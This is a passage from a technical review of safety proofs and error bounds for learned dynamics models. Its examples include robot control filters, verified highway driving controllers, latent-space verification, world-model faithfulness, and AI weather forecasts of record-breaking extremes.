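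The mismatch weakens the contraction, because an error that pushes the system off its path can also push it away from the data, where the bound on the mismatch is larger. The tube's net contraction rate is therefore the original rate minus a term proportional to M. With the constants the paper reports, the net rate is about 0.02 for a simulated rope, so the effect of old errors fades. For a quadrotor it is about −0.06, so the guaranteed tube can double in width every 11 or 12 time units. In the quadrotor runs, the average error along a flight never exceeded 0.019 and no flight ended more than 0.09 from its goal, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such small errors on much longer flights.

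The quadrotor's guarantee also needs more estimates than before. Chou and colleagues apply the same extreme-value method to five constants, again with ρ = 0.975, which makes the overall probability about 88%. As before, only M requires data from the real system.

The tests simulated a car with four state variables, a quadrotor with six state variables and two controls, and a rope with 22 state variables, which a robot drags by the head across a plane. They compared the method with four alternatives that used a cruder bound on the mismatch, left the trusted region, or did both. The table shows in how many runs the error exceeded the computed bound.

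| Bound on the mismatch | Stays in trusted region | Car (50 runs) | Quadrotor (65 runs) | Rope (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-sample bound | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0 (no plan in 19) | no plan found | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Nearest-sample bound | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The failures are more informative than the zeros because each comparison changes only one or two premises. The last row uses the same formula and the same M as the first, but outside the region where M was estimated, and the bound failed in all 65 quadrotor runs. A Lipschitz constant that seems valid near the data can therefore be far too small a short distance away.

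In the rope experiment, the method based on the largest training error stayed in the trusted region and assumed that the mismatch between data points is never greater than the worst mismatch at a data point. This assumption is false in general, and six of the ten runs broke the resulting bound.

With 22 state variables and two controls, the rope is by far the largest system in these tests. The training set had 41,000 points, whereas a grid with five points along each of the 24 axes would have 6 × 10¹⁶. The method succeeded without covering the whole space because the planner kept the rope close to the training data, which came from three demonstrations and small variations on them. A task that required a different motion would need new data.

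### Tests on hardware

Newer methods often still rely on simulation. For example, *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) evaluates a learned quadrotor model in 100 simulated runs. But *SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural-ODE-based guarantee on a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit.

Their method adds a safety filter to a surgical policy that nobody has verified. Suppose the tip of the instrument must stay out of a sphere around a blood vessel. Let b be the squared distance from the tip to the sphere's centre, minus the squared radius, so that b is positive outside the sphere. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that ensures

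db/dt ≥ −γb

for a positive constant γ. As the tip approaches the sphere, b approaches zero, and so does the rate at which the filter allows it to fall. The tip can therefore get close to the sphere but never enter it. A function used in this way is known as a control barrier function.

The filter computes db/dt from the neural ODE and subtracts an allowance for the mismatch. A second constraint keeps the robot near the states in the training demonstrations. Hu and colleagues present a theorem that the robot stays safe if it starts safe.

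The proof assumes that the mismatch never exceeds the largest error observed during execution. The nearest-sample bound has one term for the error at the data points and another for the gaps between them, and this assumption drops the second. Chou and colleagues tested a very similar assumption on the rope, where it failed in six runs out of ten. The constraint to stay near the demonstrations may not help much, because it allows distances of up to 0.5 in a workspace where the test paths were 0.30 to 0.75 metres long.

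The physical robot had to pick up a needle or a piece of gauze with a forbidden zone in the way. The unfiltered policy entered the zone in all ten trials, and the filtered policy in none. This is strong evidence that the filter helps but weak evidence for a guarantee, because even if the ten trials were independent, a failure rate of up to 26% would be consistent with them at 95% confidence. The researchers trained the neural ODE on simulated demonstrations and transferred it to the robot unchanged. They report collision rates for the physical robot but not the mismatch, so the trials don't show whether the theorem's premise was true.

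The same paper's simulations show that something in the argument was false. Hu and colleagues combined the filter with three policies, four tasks and two shapes of forbidden zone, and ran each of the 24 combinations 60 times. Collisions occurred in nine combinations, at rates of up to 18%. The average safety margin was positive even in these nine, so positive averages don't confirm that the system respects its boundaries, as the paper says they do.

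A collision refutes at least one premise without showing which. The most obvious explanation, an underestimated mismatch, does not fit the measurements well. A policy that follows a fixed path had by far the largest measured mismatch but collided in only two of its eight combinations. A policy that learned by imitation had a mismatch at least seven times smaller in every case, yet collided in seven of eight. Several other premises could be false. The theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a computer updates it in steps. It also assumes that some action satisfies both constraints at every moment. For cylindrical zones, which account for six of the nine combinations with collisions, the filter uses a smooth approximation to the zone's boundary, and some approximations of this kind classify a thin layer inside the zone as safe. To find the cause, an experimenter would have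 to record each of these quantities during the failed runs.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a quadcopter. Conformal prediction uses past examples to set a threshold that new examples from the same source should rarely cross. The modified flight policy never exceeded its safety threshold in simulation, but it occasionally did during the 30 hardware flights, five on each of six routes. Crossing the threshold means a warning rather than a crash. The paper suggests that a gap between simulation and reality was the cause, possibly due to the low-level flight controller or errors in estimating the drone's position, but does not determine which.

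### A proved controller in a simulator that broke its premises

The robot studies used models derived from data, but Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, started from a model written by hand. The organisers of ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference, had published a case study on highway driving, with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer turned the specification into equations and proved a controller safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for machines that combine software with continuous motion.

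The proof covers two cars in a single lane. The controlled car reads its sensors at least every T seconds and can always brake with at least a minimum force. The car ahead may do anything within its physical limits, including braking as hard as it can. When the controlled car is behind, its controller may choose any acceleration that will still let it stop in time after its next decision. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the controlled car can rely on braking at 3 metres per second squared, and the car ahead can brake at 5. Their stopping distances are 150 and 90 metres, so the gap must exceed 60 metres plus a car length and an allowance for reaction time. Under these rules the cars never collide, however long the trip.

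The prover also produces a formula that a program can check before each action, which makes it possible to use a neural network as the driver. If the network's action fails the check, a monitor brakes instead. A variant called a shield picks the action the network ranks highest among those that pass.

The specification and the simulator came as a pair, but they described different systems:

- In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied agents' configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15, so "braking" makes it accelerate.
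- The specification allows braking power to vary, but the simulator always provides the maximum.
- The proof allows the car ahead to brake hard at any time. The simulated drivers almost never do.
- The proof treats motion as continuous, but the simulator advances in discrete steps.
- The simulator sometimes produces speeds outside the range the specification permits.

Because of the difference over "brake", the proof did not apply to the supplied agents, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that sets the acceleration directly. It drove flawlessly in the default simulation. They then made the car ahead perform emergency stops and limited the controlled car to its minimum braking force, both of which the specification allows. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs on its own and in none with the monitor or the shield.

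A second, smaller network, trained with frequent emergency stops, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. If the runs were independent, this limits the crash rate to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but only for starting situations like those in the test. A verifier then searched every state that the proof treats as safe to start from. In under two hours, it found 11,059 regions where this same network chose an unsafe action. Simulations from one point in each region produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard, and 4,852 in the default traffic.

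The theorem rules out some of these crashes. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 with hard braking, the cars collided even when the controlled car braked as hard as it could from the start. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's time steps. A simple Euler step moves a braking car at the speed it had when the step began, so the car travels slightly too far. At ten steps per second, a car stopping from 30 metres per second goes an extra 1.5 metres. The car ahead also goes too far, but by less if it is slower, so a gap that is only just safe according to the equations can disappear. With finer steps, these crashes stopped, while almost all of the crashes that the network caused remained. The experimenters could identify the false premise by changing one premise at a time, because they could rerun the same situation with a different step size.

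The full shield compares each observed change in traffic with the changes that the equations allow, and relies on the proof only if they agree. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the equations so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check to test only whether the controlled car could still avoid a crash from the current state. They describe the shielded network as provably avoiding crashes, but the proof applies only when traffic moves as the equations allow. The absence of crashes in the simulator is therefore an experimental result from 1,000 runs.

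## Proofs about high-dimensional systems through compressed models

For a system with 26 variables, the nearest-sample bound required about 10¹⁸ measurements. Compressing the state is one way to avoid needing so many. A neural network called an encoder maps the 26 variables to two, a verifier proves the specification in this small latent space, and a theorem extends the result to the original system. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) did all three for systems known only from data in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. To their knowledge, no earlier method gave guarantees for both the translated specification and the learned latent dynamics.

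### Verifying in the latent space

Compression usually makes the dynamics ambiguous. In a small example from the paper, the state is two numbers, x and y, and each step replaces them with x + y and 0.1x − y. The encoder keeps only the sum, z = x + y. The next value of z is 1.1x, which z alone does not determine. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1 and z = 1, then x can be anything from 0 to 1, so the next z can be anything from 0 to 1.1. The latent dynamics are therefore set-valued, meaning each z leads to a set of possible next values.

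Set-valued dynamics can be sound and still very loose. In the example, two steps always multiply z by 1.1, so a system that starts at z = 1 reaches 1.1. Applying the set-valued rule twice allows anything from −1.1 to 1.1, because after the first step the rule again includes every state with the same z. As with the wrapping effect, unreachable states included at one step enlarge the set computed at the next.

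Reed and colleagues consider a system that moves in discrete steps, x(k+1) = f(x(k)), where f includes the controller. It must reach a goal region without leaving its domain or entering an unsafe region. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an encoder whose outputs are convex functions of its inputs. Further restrictions on the network are meant to ensure that all the states with the same latent value form one connected piece. If f is continuous, the possible next latent values are then connected too. The training favours encoders that keep these sets small. A decoder helps with training but plays no part in the proof.
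2. Translate the specification. Sample points from each region, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the results, and widen it. A latent value counts as unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can map to it.
3. Learn the latent dynamics. Add a hidden coordinate c that selects one of the possible next values, so that z and c together determine the next z. In the example above, c could simply be x. One network computes c from the full state, and a Gaussian process learns the next latent value as a function of z and c.
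4. Bound the error. In each latent coordinate, the prediction is off by at most Bσ(z, c), where σ is the Gaussian process's standard deviation and B is an upper bound on the kernel norm of the true function. For each z, take the range of predictions over all c and widen it by the largest such error.
5. Build a finite abstraction. Divide the latent space into cells, and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that the widened predictions touch. Every real trajectory then follows some path of arrows.
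6. Use standard model-checking software to find the cells from which every path reaches the goal safely.

Under the theorem, every original state that encodes into one of these cells satisfies the specification. A user can check a particular starting state by encoding it and looking up its cell. The stated confidence of 99.99% applies only to the random sampling in the second step. The error bound in the fourth step holds with certainty if B is valid.

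### Systems with three, six and 26 variables

Reed and colleagues compressed three systems to two latent dimensions each. The table gives averages over five trials on a desktop computer. Each final Gaussian process used 1,000 data points.

| System | Data for encoder | Data for kernel | Time to build abstraction (s) | Latent volume verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 10,000 | 10,000 | 495 | over 99.9% |
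| 6 variables | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1,817 | 100% |
| 6 variables, obstacle | 15,000 | 10,000 | 4,227 | 47% |
| 26 variables | 10,000 | 30,000 | 6,239 | 48% |

Training took much less time. For the largest system, the encoder took about eight minutes to train and the Gaussian process about one minute. Model checking took less than a second per round.

In the three-variable system, two variables rotate around the origin while all three shrink to 70% of their size at each step, and the goal is a small cube at the origin. Every trajectory reaches the goal, but the researchers could not prove this with an abstraction built from data in the original three dimensions. If a cell covers values of one variable from 0.22 to 0.30, one step takes them to between 0.154 and 0.21, outside the cell. But with an error bound of 0.02, the predictions reach 0.23, so the abstraction has an arrow from the cell to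 itself, and a model checker must allow for a path that loops there forever. With the true equations, the proof covered the whole cube. Reed and colleagues attribute the success of the latent version to an encoder that mixes slow-moving variables with fast-moving ones.

The six-variable system has the same three variables plus three more that are functions of the third. Working in all six dimensions, the verifier ran for 51 minutes, and the only states it proved could reach the goal were those already in it. Working in the latent space, it verified the entire space. When the researchers added an obstacle, the verified share of the latent space fell to 47%, even though the obstacle fills less than 1% of the cube in the first three variables and the equations imply that at most about 12% of starting states ever hit it. Most of that loss occurs because the verification is conservative. Even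 in the cells that the verifier classified as certain to fail, only about 40% of simulated trajectories collided, and the rest reached the goal safely.

The 26-variable system is a simulated robot that must drive around obstacles to a goal. Its state is two position coordinates and 24 distance readings from a simulated LiDAR, a laser range sensor. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers it using only the readings and the direction of the goal. The proof covers 48% of the latent volume. The paper does not report the share of the robot's starting states covered, which can differ a lot from 48% because the encoder may stretch some parts of the room and squeeze others.

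### Where the cost of dimension goes

Compression removes the cost of dividing up the state space. With 100 cells along each axis, 26 dimensions would need 10⁵² cells and two dimensions need 10,000. The proof, however, has several premises about the original 26-dimensional system:

- Sensors measure every state variable, and the data are independent samples without noise.
- B is a valid upper bound on the kernel norm, which data cannot confirm.
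- The latent state and c together determine the next latent state. In the experiments c is a single number, so three numbers have to carry all the relevant information.
- The system never leaves its domain. The specification requires this, but in the experiments the researchers assume it.

Compression shifts most of the difficulty of high dimensions to the third premise. A 26-variable system could depend on another combination of variables in a region without data, and ruling this out by measurement would again require data covering all 26 dimensions. The premise is plausible in the experiments because none of the systems has more than three independent variables. The robot has only two, since in a fixed room its position determines all 24 readings. If someone left a box on the floor, the same position would produce different readings and different steering, and the proof would no longer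 apply.

The robot example also fits poorly with the assumption about B. When the robot passes the corner of an obstacle, a distance reading can jump, but the kernel in the experiments describes only very smooth functions. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that the function of z and c can still be continuous and cover the jump by filling in the values between, which makes the abstraction more cautious. However, their suggested way of obtaining B starts from a Lipschitz constant for the original dynamics, which a function that jumps doesn't have.

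Dimension also matters when the method translates regions into the latent space. The paper gives a formula for how far to widen the shape around the encoded samples, but in high dimensions the result can be much too small. For example, an encoder that keeps just two coordinates maps the unit ball in 26 dimensions to a disc of radius 1. Very little of the ball's volume maps to the edge of that disc, so the furthest of 500,000 random samples typically lands only about 0.8 from the centre. The formula widens the shape by less than 0.001, which leaves out the outer part of the disc and any unsafe states that map there. In the experiments, Reed and colleagues sampled only physically possible combinations of variables. For the robot, this presumably means choosing a position and computing the readings. The sampling would then be effectively two-dimensional and the problem would largely disappear,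 but the method would require knowing how the readings depend on position.

The 26-dimensional result is a proof about a system with many variables but few degrees of freedom, and the method could save a great deal of computation on such systems. The theorem is equally valid for a system with 26 independent variables, but 30,000 samples would be too few to justify its premises.

### Moving fronts and the limits of linear compression

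Engineers were compressing physical models long before neural encoders existed. In the position paper *Reduced-Order Models*, Ghosh (2026) argues that these older models have the same parts as today's learned world models, plus error bounds that the learned ones lack. One example is a model used to control the cooling of a data centre. It compressed readings from about 100 temperature sensors into ten or fewer coefficients, each the weight of a fixed temperature pattern. The model supplied an error bound for each prediction before the controller used it. The bound was a few percent for conditions within the range of earlier measurements and about ten percent outside it. The predictions were valid for only tens of seconds. Some of the constants came from experiments in that one building, so even these bounds depended partly on measurement.

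A model of this kind is linear, since it describes every state as a weighted sum of n fixed patterns. The Kolmogorov n-width is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of n patterns can achieve. If the width falls quickly as n grows, a few patterns are enough, as they were for the data centre. The width falls slowly for systems dominated by things that move from place to place.

When hot water pushes cold water out of a pipe, the temperature is 1 behind the front and 0 ahead of it, so one number, the position of the front, describes the whole state. With 100 thermometers along the pipe, there are 100 possible readings with at least one hot thermometer, and none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear model needs 100 patterns to reproduce them all exactly. Allowing some error reduces the number of patterns needed, but the error falls slowly as patterns are added. For a pipe of length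 1, with error measured as the root mean square along the pipe, the n-width (the smallest worst-case error possible with n patterns) lies between 1/(4√n) and 1/(2√n). An error of 0.01 therefore takes at least 625 patterns, and halving the error takes about four times as many.

A nonlinear model can avoid this limit by storing the position of the front. Even a linear encoder can find the position by averaging the thermometer readings, but it is hard to reconstruct the temperatures from that position with a weighted sum. Reed and colleagues' proof never reconstructs the state, so the Kolmogorov width does not limit it.

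Ghosh proposes using a large learned world model to suggest actions and a reduced model with proven error bounds to accept or reject each one. Mehmood and colleagues tested a similar design on simulated aircraft, with a reduced model inside the decision module.

However, the checker's certificate may not cover the situations in which the large model is most useful. A linear reduced model can't give a tight bound for a moving front, so a checker that uses one would have to veto nearly every action. With a certified horizon of only tens of seconds, each approved action would also have to leave the system in a recoverable state. Ghosh treats useful certificates for learned dynamics as an open problem and asks for refusals that are "informative rather than vacuous". The paper reports no test of the combined design.

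### Latent safety filters

Robots that work from camera images have far more than 26 inputs. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, handle them with a latent safety filter, which checks each proposed action inside a learned world model. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a score ℓ(z) that is negative for latent states that represent a failure. Reinforcement learning within the world model then approximates a function V that satisfies

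V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over the robot's actions and z′ is the predicted next latent state. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. The filter overrides an action when V at the predicted next state falls to a threshold slightly above zero.

This makes it possible to guard against failures that nobody knows how to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. In hardware tests, a deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. In a simulated driving task with a known solution, the image-based filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter that had access to the true state.

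None of this proves anything about the latent dynamics. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model, the specification and the verifier are all learned approximations, and Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances for this reason. In their tests, the filter wrongly rejected some safe states and failed to prevent some failures. When the training data for the driving task contained no right turns, it classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid failure only by turning right. When the robot handled bags of a different, stiffer material, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three kinds. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to those in the training data, but the learned dynamics did not generalise to them.

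Later work tries to detect such errors during operation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the world model, outside its training data, predicts that the robot jumps from the edge of failure to a safe state, so the filter wrongly accepts the action. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image, sizes an uncertainty region from recent errors, and takes the lowest V in that region. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines reachable sets in the latent space with a planner and aims for probabilistic safety, but its safety score is also learned.

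Checking the latent predictions cannot reveal what the encoder discards. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system whose latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. A simple case would be a robot whose latent state records its position but not its battery temperature, which rises by 10% at every step. The predicted positions are perfect, and no monitor that sees only the latent state can detect the rising temperature. With this encoder, Reed and colleagues' method would instead count every latent value as unsafe, because the battery can overheat at any position, and the verifier would prove nothing.

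The same paper shows that a latent certificate does transfer to the real system, with two safety margins, if differences in the discarded variables die out over time. One margin covers the error of the latent model, and the other covers how much safety can vary among states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. For linear systems, under some further conditions, a finite margin exists only if every discarded quantity that matters for safety either affects the latent signals or dies out by itself.

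Computing these margins requires the true state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) replaces the second margin with an overlap that experimenters can calculate from recorded actions. They group the recordings into cells, each containing similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions are in such mixed cells, the overlap is 20%. Any filter that makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded unsafe action must then also reject at least 20% of the safe ones.

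Their filter uses a finer classifier and sets its threshold by conformal prediction. With 99 held-out unsafe actions, it can limit the chance of accepting a new unsafe action to 1% with any encoder, though a poor encoder leads to more refusals. In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap and refused the fewest safe actions. The 1% bound no longer applies if a new planner proposes different kinds of unsafe action.

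### Models learned to be verifiable

Designers could train a world model so that a verifier can analyse it from the start, instead of adding a filter to a finished model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* sets out a research agenda for this and presents it as compatible with guaranteed-safe AI. The agent would derive its rewards from a logical specification, and a verifier would check its model throughout training. The agent would also keep estimating the error in its compressed model and use that estimate to decide how far ahead to plan.

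The paper's running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that the world model predicts to be safe, but the model has no data about the forklifts there. A verifier that used only the model would approve the shortcut, so the agenda calls for error estimates that mark the route as uncertified. Existing estimates suit this purpose poorly because, according to the paper, they are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space, neither of which a learning robot has.

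A related idea is to accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every model consistent with the data. This works in small, discrete problems with a lot of data. Recent theory extends it to deep networks but does not provide practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

In the agenda's proposal for unfamiliar situations, a large language model writes a new world model as a short program in the input language of a model checker. The checker returns any counterexamples to the specification, and the language model revises the program. The robot then acts on the result, collects new observations and repeats the process. People could read and audit such a program much more easily than a network's weights. But a program that leaves out the forklifts can pass every check, and people may not notice the omission until the robot encounters one.

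## Measurements of large learned world models

Nobody has verified a learned model of the size that guaranteed-safe AI would need. Researchers have measured how closely some large models match their environments, but most of these measurements are averages over many test cases. Premise B requires a limit on the largest error anywhere in a region, and a model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in part of that region.

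### Latent rollouts in simple environments

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, asked whether world models that control a system successfully have also learned how it moves. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is s. Let f be the true transition from one step to the next, and f̂ the learned one. They call the model faithful if it meets two conditions:

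- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and every action a. Encoding the state and then predicting gives the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding.
- No two different states have the same latent state, so the encoder loses no information.

The first condition means that the mismatch in the latent space is zero at every state. The second is stricter than a safety proof requires, since Reed and colleagues proved specifications using encoders that discard information.

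To measure departures from the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions. The model encodes the start of an episode, then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions without any new observations. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) compares the prediction with the latent state that the encoder infers from what really happened:

LRC(H) = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the actual latent states from their average).

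The sums run over all episodes and latent coordinates. An LRC of 100% means exact prediction, and 0% means the model does no better than always predicting the average latent state.

They tested three models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to earn reward, TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstruction, and LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, which a separate planner then uses. The environments were a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a two-jointed arm, with three, five and six state variables. Each model had one version trained on the true state and another trained on images. For the cart and pole, LRC after ten steps was:

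| Model | Trained on the true state | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Across the environments, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve their tasks despite very low LRC, so high reward did not imply accurate dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward permits shortcuts, or that other parts of the agent compensate for poor predictions. The controller also receives a new observation at every step, which limits how far its errors can build up. LeWM, by contrast, predicted ten steps well from images but reached a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from the true state, because swinging the pole up requires planning much further ahead.

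Images are difficult partly because a single frame doesn't show velocity. When the experimenters supplied the true velocities at the start of each prediction, TD-MPC2's LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3's did not improve. The form of the input also matters. LeWM failed at the task when the experimenters passed the true state through two or more layers of an invertible scrambling function, even though the scrambled state contained the same information.

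A low LRC doesn't prove that the learned transition is wrong. In a control experiment with the simulator's exact transitions and a noisy encoder, LRC collapsed, though the reward could stay high.

A high LRC doesn't establish Premise B either. LeWM's LRC after 30 steps was 99.9% when it was trained on the true state. Over 1,000 episodes, a model could have that LRC if 999 predictions were exact and one was as far off as a typical latent state is from the average.

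The experimenters could have looked for the worst case, because they had the simulator. They mapped the cart-and-pole errors over the state space and found that the errors grew at high speeds. Starting the simulator in many states and searching for the largest error would have given a lower bound on the worst-case mismatch. A certified upper bound may be feasible for the versions trained on the true state, since the cart and pole have only five state variables and one control. With images, verification would also have to account for how every state looks to the camera.

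Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples and do not claim that all latent world models fail this way. In a similar test, *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) finds that TD-MPC2's predictions for a pendulum match the simulator over some horizons, most consistently at ten steps. Interventions on the model's internal representation did not establish that it had recovered the pendulum's equations.

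### Forecast skill from forty years of weather

Learned weather models are dynamics models on a far larger scale, and their forecasts are tested against new observations every day. FourCastNet, one of the earlier models, describes the atmosphere by 20 variables at each point of a quarter-degree grid, or about 21 million numbers, and predicts six hours at a time. It was trained on about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2015, taken from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

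*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. This nearest-sample bound assumes a method that looks up the most similar past state. But a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on ERA5, a far shorter record, gives skilful forecasts for 9.1 days. A forecast counts as skilful if the predicted and actual departures from normal, in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, have a correlation above 0.6.

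So a forecast that is good on average needs far less data than a guarantee for every state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference partly to networks fitting a smooth map instead of looking up neighbours, and partly to their learning from similar weather in other parts of the world.

The newest models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, instead of a single forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on temperatures and winds over land in 2022 that broke local records for the month. The score penalises both missed records and false alarms. The table gives the range of improvement over ECMWF's ensemble across the four models.

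| Event | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat beyond the record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Heat far beyond the record | 55–62% | 26–46% |
| Cold beyond the record | 34–41% | 9–17% |

("Far beyond" means by at least two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum.) The wind results were more mixed. At two days, three models were 16 to 19% better than ECMWF and the fourth was 29% worse.

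*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that learned ensembles did better in all regions and at all lead times considered, and confirmed this with weather station data. AI models are improving so quickly that *WeatherNext 3* (2026) calls the gap between them and ECMWF's ensemble "generally quite large".

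Forecasters already rely on large learned world models. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones. The model has run live since June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center has adopted it. Its forecasts of a storm's path gain more than a day of lead time over those of the best global models. Its designers didn't build it to provide an error bound, and forecasters don't need one to choose between models.

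### Average scores and extreme weather

Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models underestimate record-breaking weather, and do so by more when the record is broken by a larger margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that this could happen even with an ideal forecast of the average outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 44 degrees. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 40. If it is then evaluated only on the days that reached 44, its forecast will be four degrees too low every time. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also finds that the ranking of models depends strongly on the choice of score.

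An ensemble avoids this problem because it can give some probability to 44 degrees. It is also closer to the kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues want. A safety proof is overcautious if its model overestimates the probability of dangerous heat, but it can be wrong if the model underestimates that probability.

The scores treat missed extremes and false alarms more evenly. In two-day forecasts of heat far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than ECMWF's ensemble. But it scored 18% worse in the 28 cases where such heat occurred, so its advantage came from fewer false alarms. The average probability it gave such heat was about two-thirds of the observed frequency, while the ensemble's was about eight times the observed frequency. The 18% doesn't show that ECMWF's forecasts are better overall, because scoring only the cases where such heat occurred favours a system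 that predicts it too often. ECMWF's ensemble may still be the safer premise for a proof about heat. The evidence for either conclusion is weak, because there were only 28 cases and some were probably neighbouring points in the same heatwave.

A global average error depends little on errors in rare events such as cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) notes that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors were equal everywhere and then tripled at those points, its global root-mean-square error would rise by only 2%. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore scored the storms separately. The learned model FGN predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting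 Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that an older learned model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare tracks that turn suddenly.

These studies could have reported the largest error in their records, which would be a lower bound on the worst case. They could not have found an upper bound for every state of the atmosphere, because no dataset can cover the possible combinations of 21 million variables. A weaker statistical guarantee, for weather drawn from a fixed distribution, is also hard to obtain. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked forecasts at 710 times in 2022. If those times were independent and every error stayed below some limit, we could say with 95% confidence that errors exceed that limit at most about 0.4% of the time. But weather twelve hours apart is strongly correlated, and a changing climate alters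 the distribution.

The true state of the atmosphere is also uncertain. When Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts with ERA5, all four AI models had better overall temperature scores than ECMWF's ensemble at two days. When they used ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference instead, three of the four were between 43% and 61% worse. Both references are estimates that combine observations with a model, so a measured trajectory error smaller than the difference between them would be little evidence of how close a forecast is to the true state.

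### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This cut a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on the remaining data, five on the full data, and five on data with the same amount removed at random but the strong storms kept.

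All the networks then forecast 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Each network started from 51 slightly different initial states per storm, giving 5,100 forecasts per training set.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Forecasts from those trained only on weaker storms barely fell below 980 hectopascals and never reached the lowest observed pressures. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and for Hurricane Lee in 2023 the result looked like a plausible forecast of a moderate Category 3 storm.

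Yet all the networks had similar scores for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, so those scores could not show whether a network missed every Category 5 storm or forecast them fairly well.

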